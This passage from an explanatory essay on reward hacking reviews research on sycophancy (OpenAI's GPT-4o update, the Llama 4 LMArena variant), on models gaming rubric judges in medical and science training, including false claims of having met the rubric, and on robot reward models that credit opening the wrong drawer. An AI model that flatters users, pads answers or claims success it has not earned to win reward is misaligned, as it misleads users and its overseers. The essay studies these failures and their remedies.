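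The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

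This case comes from a product with 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, a scale no laboratory experiment can match. It is weak evidence about causes, however, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, publishes no measurements of sycophancy, and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The update looked better to users than it did to OpenAI after release, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the model got worse at answering questions correctly.

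### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for when training makes a policy agree more often with a user's mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / b) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

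Suppose every correction scores 0.60, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.50 and the other 10%, the unusually charming ones, score 0.90. Corrections have the higher average reward (0.60 against 0.54), and at b = 1 training makes agreement slightly rarer. At b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.3, because the few charming answers dominate m₁. A developer who tested the reward model by comparing average scores would wrongly expect agreement to become rarer in this case too.

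The effect also depends on how likely the policy is to agree with a mistake to begin with. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 raises a 50% chance of agreeing to 70%, but a 1% chance to only 2.3%. A model that already gives the right answer reliably therefore has some protection, as long as the training isn't too strong.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters reward agreement with a false claim because they often share the mistake, especially when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who asked the questions. If this explanation is right, independent raters should produce less sycophantic rewards, but they leave this as a conjecture.

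The paper proposes subtracting b × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a mistake. In the example with charming answers, this penalty is 0.085, just enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. The resulting policy is closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other policy that keeps agreement at that rate. The paper does not test the penalty in training, and the penalty depends on a detector that recognises even implied agreement.

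The penalty also corrects only one feature, so optimization pressure could shift to another, as it did with the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues studied answers to people who had described a personal dispute and were judged at fault by other readers. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage agreement. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training run with the length penalty.

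Keeping agreement at its starting rate solves only part of the problem if the starting policy already agrees too much. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to the released assistants. They measured two behaviours on multiple-choice questions: deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and abandoning an answer after the user objects.

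Every base model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training changed its answer more often than its base model did, including versions that had only been trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. So rewarding approval can't fully explain either behaviour, although it may amplify both.

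When the objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model that was weighing evidence should have given up the firmly held ones less often. This pattern looks more like learned compliance, as one would expect if training had rewarded going along with the user.

### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

Votes can also influence which version of a model a developer submits. In its April 2025 announcement of the Llama 4 models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That version ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public.

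The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version's answers were longer than usual, with heavy formatting and many emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had accounted for most of its advantage over the standard version, it should have fallen much further. A later analysis by Arena (formerly LMArena) also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone. The experimental version dropped again, along with other expressive models such as Grok-3. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones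 slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users ask the models to insult them for fun.

These adjustments can only account for features that someone has thought to measure. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because neighbouring models often have nearly the same score, according to The Decoder. But the gap between the two versions of Maverick is large enough to suggest that optimising for votes can make a model look much stronger than the one people receive.

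A company can get some of this advantage without any training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and criticises rules that let companies withhold scores they don't like. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will exceed the true value by about two standard errors on average. If the variants also differ in style, choosing the winner selects for whatever voters like, much as keeping the highest-scoring of several answers selects for whatever raises a reward model's score.

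This evidence doesn't show that the experimental version hid errors. Users may have enjoyed its enthusiasm and still noticed its mistakes. LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Fact-checking those answers could show whether the style won votes for correct and incorrect answers alike, or mainly for incorrect ones.

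## Medical and science answers graded by checklist

A rubric is a weighted checklist of criteria for answers to a particular question. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. This makes the reasons for a grade explicit, unlike a vote for one chat answer over another, which doesn't record why the voter preferred it. Developers use rubrics to train models on questions that have no single correct answer, including many in medicine and science.

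A checklist with a line for every part of the task would stop a policy from earning full marks for the conspicuous parts alone. But the judge can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and the checklist can omit something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured these two failures separately.

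### The rubric reward and its judges

Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. The judge's verdict g is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ w × g + Σ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|,

where the first sum covers the positive weights, the second covers the negative ones and the third covers them all.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for listing two warning signs and −2 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that says when to call, lists one warning sign and mentions no dose scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, where the 2 is for avoiding the penalty. If the judge mistakenly counts the one warning sign as two, the answer scores 1. It also scores 1 if it lists both signs but buries them in ten pages of half-true advice, because no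 criterion covers the extra advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. They used a weak judge and a strong judge with each prompt set, which gave four main training runs. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in both fields but costs much more to run.

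The panel consisted of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. They scored 79 to 81 for agreement with human experts' verdicts, where 100 is perfect. The weak judge scored 75 to 76, but the strong judge scored 80, as high as the panel. The panel is therefore a good check on the weak judge, but when it disagrees with the strong judge, it is less clear which is right.

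### Credit for unmet criteria

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits.

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, the rate rose about as much for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter model.

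The rate can rise without any increase in false credits if the model gains fewer real ones. A model that gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones has a rate of 40%, but if it later gains 20 real and 40 false, the rate is 67%. The rewards are clearer evidence. The weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36.

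The model therefore looked much better than it was, and training ran slightly too long, but the panel still found that it met many more criteria than before training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds of error. The table gives the share of each, with an invented example.

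| Judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36% | lists at least three symptoms | two symptoms |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | explains why the patient needs a scan | a recommendation to have a scan |
| Matching too loosely | 29% | states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | a remark that pregnancy affects the blood |

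In each example the judge detects something relevant but misses what is absent, as we would expect if salience drives the errors. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Those proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more answers that triggered the types of error the judges already made, rather than finding new types.

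### Biases planted in a judge

We can't tell from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs what any single bias does, because the weak judge made many kinds of error at once. To find out, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, which was a specific word, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

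The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight set-ups. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4, but one trained with the self-praise bonus scored only 36.1. Since the bonus was the only difference between the two trained models, this is good evidence that a judge's bias can lower true performance. The damage depends on the bias, since models trained with the word and blessing bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model.

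How soon a policy exploited a bias seemed to depend on whether the favoured feature was more common in good answers or poor ones early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and exploitation took more than 450 steps to set in. Favoured words and blessings were about equally common in both, and exploitation set in after 68 to 116 steps. With only six cases, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that policies readily pick up superficial features that accompany good work, because training on good answers makes those features more common too.

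Models can also learn to praise their own answers when nobody has deliberately added a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited, which seems a sensible precaution for any rubric judge.

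### Better marks for worse answers

A judge that never made these errors could still reward the wrong answers. For 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

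| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The same judges reversed their preference without the rubric, so errors by a weak judge can't explain the result. But their instructions may explain part of it. When judging without the rubric, they had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. On the scale for factual correctness, an answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, so they would lose points for correctness even if the same share of their claims was wrong.

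Later results suggest that such instructions matter a great deal. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same medical prompts. One of these models beat the original on 20.7% of prompts with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and on 88.6% with a different set. Ryu and colleagues didn't report the second test for a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so we don't know how much that model's losses depend on the wording of the instructions.

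*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives stronger evidence that medical answers really got worse. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used a language model to grade the answers on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it clearly states that the user needs emergency care. The average score on these criteria over three runs fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

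The evidence from science is weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues' best science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judge had no rubric, but its overall rating fell by just 0.31. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained science model in 90% of comparisons and another in about 1%. Because the judges disagreed so much, it is still unclear whether rubric training makes science answers worse.

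### Criteria for what is present and what is absent

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria require something to appear in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while absence-based criteria require something not to appear, such as a false statement or an invented rule.

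| | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

(The remaining weight belongs to criteria that fit neither class.) The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can advise the user to see a doctor in almost any answer, whether or not the rest of the answer is sound.

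These results come close to directly measuring how much a policy neglects the parts of a task that count little toward its reward. The rubric weights show how much each part counts, and the original model provides a baseline. The parts with most of the weight improved, while those with little weight stayed the same or got slightly worse. Conciseness, which most of these rubrics hardly mention, fell the most. Researchers could see from the checklist what the reward was missing, whereas in the earlier cases they usually had to guess.

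The two-point fall in absence-based criteria is small for a single run, and it combines a 2.9-point rise in criteria that check correctness with a 6.3-point fall in those that forbid something. The measurement also lacks a control in which the same model trained on true quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the mechanism correlational because they did not test whether changing the mix of criteria changed the answers. They found that as answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones, they also met more presence-based criteria. Rubrics that reward additions could have caused this, but so could some other feature of the training that lengthened the answers. Meeting more presence-based criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false, so the number of false claims may have risen because the answers made more claims overall.

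### Tests of the mechanism

Later studies did intervene. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward responded to salience, because the edits changed what the judge could notice separately from what the patient needed.

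The paper blames the way the reward adds criteria up. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria and one of them is to send the user to hospital. A model that misses it loses 1/30 of the reward, and can more than recover the loss by mentioning two extra conditions. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined the verdicts:

| Medical reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
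|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

Changing the sum recovered a third or more of the loss, so addition does cause some of the damage. This test does not explain the rest. Shortening the answers barely helped, which suggests that length was a by-product of the problem rather than its source. Similarly, a length penalty on chat answers can shorten them without removing the bias.

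Ryu and colleagues tested the missing penalties more directly, using the same original model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. A model trained on the ordinary rubric reward beat the original on only 3.1% of prompts when the judge had no rubric. Giving absence-based criteria more weight raised this to 8.5%. The small gain suggests that their low weight was not the main problem.

What did help was a charge on everything the answer contains. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and defined precision P as the share that are both necessary and correct. They combined it with the ordinary rubric score S, using in the simplest version

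reward = 2PS / (P + S).

An answer with a rubric score of 0.36 and a precision of 0.25 gets a reward of 0.30. If cutting the padding lowered the rubric score to 0.33 but raised precision to 0.53, the reward would rise to 0.41. The model trained with this reward beat the original model on 68.0% of prompts. Its answers were less than half as long as those from ordinary rubric training, but they scored about three points lower on the rubric.

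Some of that success follows from the design, since the judges were looking for the same correctness and concision that the new reward favors. But the comparison with reweighting is still informative. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than every way it could go wrong, so putting extra weight on the few errors they did list leaves most errors unpenalized. Together, the two studies provide reasonably good support for a causal explanation of Mahmoud and colleagues' correlation, at least in medicine: the reward gives credit for each addition but barely penalizes the problems that come with it.

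### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it kept the exploitation rate low. Overall quality, which one reference judge rated without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a stronger judge can't deduct points for faults that the rubric doesn't mention, and neither could several judges combined if they all used the same rubric.

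A developer who can afford only a weak judge might instead stop training before the false credits take over. For this, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, which requires no reference judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how probable those answers would have been without it:

gap = average of [ln p(answer, given the question) − ln p(answer, given the question and rubric)],

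where each logarithm is an average per token. If the policy gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4 / 0.5), or about −0.22. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at that point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the weak judge's own score peaked. The gap is therefore a good signal of when to stop, but using it would have prevented only a small loss in these runs.

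The gap also measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so it would have given a developer no reason to stop, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### Dropping and repairing criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to exploit during training. At each step they randomly remove 30% to 50% of the criteria, but grade every answer to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is removed, while a broadly better answer still scores well.

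They trained models with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models on prompts from separate benchmarks.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

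Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With dropout, the science model lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when trained on the full rubric. The peaks were nearly equal, so stopping training near the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Removing 60% of the criteria left the medical model slightly worse than it was without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

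Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria require numbered headings and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The run with the full rubric averaged 23.2. The gains in medicine are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing. The reference judge used a rubric throughout, so these scores don't measure whether dropout helps with faults that rubrics omit.

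*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics for those omissions before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that the rubric gives full marks, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. One rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The repaired version also checks the city's location.

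The repaired rubrics were right about which of two answers was better 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics without repair. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons on general chat benchmarks, and kept their lead after adjustments for length and style. The paper calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is a fair description because the study didn't track the proxy reward against a reference judge during training.

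How well repair would work in medicine may depend on the length of the rubric. On one benchmark, RubricArmor's rubrics averaged fewer than five criteria, so a new criterion counted for about a fifth of the reward. The medical rubrics in the dropout experiments averaged about 30, so a repaired criterion would count for only about a thirtieth, and a policy could still make up for failing it by adding more advice.

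## A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Rubric judges often gave credit for answers that nearly met a criterion, such as those listing two symptoms instead of three. Reward models for robots can make a similar mistake about objects. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored video of each attempt. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by about as much.

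### Scoring a robot from video

Reward models for robots now usually start from a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes eight frames of a video and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". For each frame, the model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed and how likely it is that the task is done.

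Robometer learned from more than a million recordings. For a successful demonstration, the progress score it should predict rises from 0 to 1 over time. It also learned from pairs of videos in which one shows the task done better. Some pairs contain a good attempt and a poor one, and others contain a video and a version of it that runs partly backwards. A third kind pairs a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task, for which the correct progress score is zero throughout. These pairs are supposed to make the score depend on the instruction.

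In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they made examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot hadn't carried out. Under their rules, handling the wrong object scores 1. When the larger of their two models, RoboReward-8B, provided the reward on a real robot, success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person judged each attempt.

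These models can still give high scores to failed attempts. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave it 5 out of 5. When they asked for a description of the video, the model wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. It also gave full marks to a robot that held a toy above a towel instead of putting it down, an error much like the one behind the 2017 grasping illusion.

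Liang and colleagues trained a real robot to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table, using a reward model to decide when an attempt had succeeded. The smaller RoboReward-4B declared success correctly 6 times and falsely 45 times, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer declared success 18 times and was right each time. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward-4B.

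A robot can improve a great deal even when most of its credited successes are false. In a two-stage task, though, RoboReward-4B often gave the top score when the robot dropped a toy corn cob near a pot instead of in it, and the robot's success rate stayed at 20%. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and the developers of the winning model made the comparison. Luo and colleagues later found the same kind of error in Robometer.

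### What training did to the drawers

In their main task, the upper drawer starts partly open and the robot has to open the middle one. The simulator records how far each drawer moves, which the reward model never sees, and these records sort every attempt into one of three outcomes:

- *Success*: the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- *Wrong-drawer failure*: the middle drawer doesn't, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
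- *Other failure*: anything else.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. The control differed only in its reward, which was the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

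| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Comparing the runs gives strong evidence that the learned reward caused the rise. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five runs with Robometer, while in the five control runs they changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points. Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the control, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 11.6. The result also held when they changed how far the upper drawer had to move to count as open.

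The wrong-drawer problem also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials with the starting policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies, compared with 10.0% with the control policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and to 20.0% with the control policies.

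Success in simulation rose from 17% to 27%, but an observer who couldn't tell the drawers apart would think it had risen from 31% to 52%. The overestimate grew from 14 points to 25, which makes this a clear case of staged success. It isn't neglect, because the robot opened the middle drawer more often than before. The robot trained on Robometer got better at pulling drawers open but no better at choosing between them. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-drawer failure, the share of successes hardly changed under Robometer (55% before, 52% after), while it rose to 66% in the control.

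The rise in success also overstates the improvement, because an attempt counts as a success if the middle drawer is open, even if the upper one is open too. Over the eight Robometer runs, about half of the rise came from attempts that opened both drawers, compared with about a quarter in the control. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points under Robometer, less than half the 10.8-point rise in the control.

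In a second set of drawer experiments, true success sometimes fell too. The robot's policy turns random noise into arm movements. Luo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose in all five runs and success fell clearly in three. In one of those three, successes fell from 12 of 64 attempts to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on true completion reached 54 successes from the same start, so the robot could do the task. The drop in success under Robometer was overoptimisation. Because the selector could choose only among existing behaviours, it could concentrate almost entirely on the one that scored highest.

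### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a developer normally checks that the reward model scores successes higher than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every success outscores every failure, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

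On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was a respectable 0.850. But it was 0.914 for successes against other failures and only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The first figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.76. In most failures the robot accomplished very little, so they were easy to recognise, and they account for most of the average.

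Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score for successful drawer attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. But when the instruction was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, though by a much smaller margin.

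This comes close to a direct test of salience, since the images stayed the same and only the correct answer changed. The score depended heavily on whether a drawer opened and hardly at all on the word specifying which one. However, the result isn't evidence about what people notice, because Robometer's training labels came mostly from the timing of demonstrations and from automatic comparisons. A person watching the video would easily see which drawer had opened.

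A developer would also check that success rises during training, and it did. The control shows that it could have risen further, but a developer couldn't run that control, because developers use a learned reward when they have no measure of true completion to train on.

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of policies trained on it. This is compatible with the previous finding, although it looks like contrary evidence. Accuracy may well predict how much success will increase, but a developer who measures only success won't find out what else has increased with it.

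### Predicting the failure before training

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Because both outcomes scored well above average, both should have become more common under the reweighting rule.

The extra wrong-drawer failures should then come mainly from other failures rather than from successes. Luo and colleagues could check this for a second starting policy, already partly trained on learned rewards, by comparing its results under the same test conditions before and after further training. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

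They had already seen the drawer results when they applied the rule to them, so a stacking task is a better test. A robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position and ignored its colour. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, this preference affected the score more than the difference between the cubes did.

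The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it sat in the second position. They recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
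| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. A control reward for stacking the right cube eliminated decoy stacks in the first arrangement, so Robometer's preference caused the increase there. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to well over 80%, so swapping two cubes was enough to change the reward from very harmful to very good.

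The third arrangement is the most informative. Robometer's rewards distinguished the cubes when the decoy was blue and, averaged over both decoys, favoured the target's position. If the policy could respond to each decoy separately, decoy stacks should have increased whenever the decoy was near-red. They decreased with both colours, as expected if the policy made one choice of position for both.

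In the experiments that trained only a selector, which also covered stacking and another reward model, wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of 29 settings. The rule doesn't predict an increase in every setting, and its predictions closely tracked the measured changes, with a rank correlation of 0.89 over the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could apply it. Those predictions used the reward gain each run reached, so they are stronger evidence that the rule describes training well than that it can forecast the size of a change.

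### A check that needs only the starting policy

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check developers can run before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common.

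The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, few enough for a person to label by watching videos. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the whole policy, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. The check would also have worked on footage of the real robot, where Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 over all trials.

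The hard part of the check is deciding which attempts a failure could replace. For the drawers, the researchers used all attempts. For the cubes, they used only those that stacked the target, because the policy was choosing between two positions. If they had compared decoy stacks with all attempts in the second arrangement, the check would have given a false alarm, because the decoy stacks' 0.52 is well above the overall average of 0.34. A developer has to understand how the starting policy behaves before trusting the check's result.

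The developer also has to know which failure to look for. Opening the wrong drawer is an obvious one, but a check for wrong objects won't detect that the robot has started to slam the right drawer. The check also can't score a failure that the starting policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check gives a warning, the developer has to change the reward. Weaker optimisation only delays the problem, because wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each video under both instructions and subtracting the "top drawer" score from the "middle drawer" score. The ranking of successes against wrong-drawer failures got worse, with an AUROC of 0.19.

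The successful fix was to change the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns to the state it was in at each of the eight frames. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and draws the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show a robot arm beside an unchanged cabinet.

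On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes barely changed, at 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase, and training confirmed it:

| | Robometer | Re-rendered Robometer | True completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer, change in success | +10.2 | +14.1 | +13.9 |
| Simulated drawer, change in wrong-drawer failures | +10.9 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
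| Physical robot, success after training | 17.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
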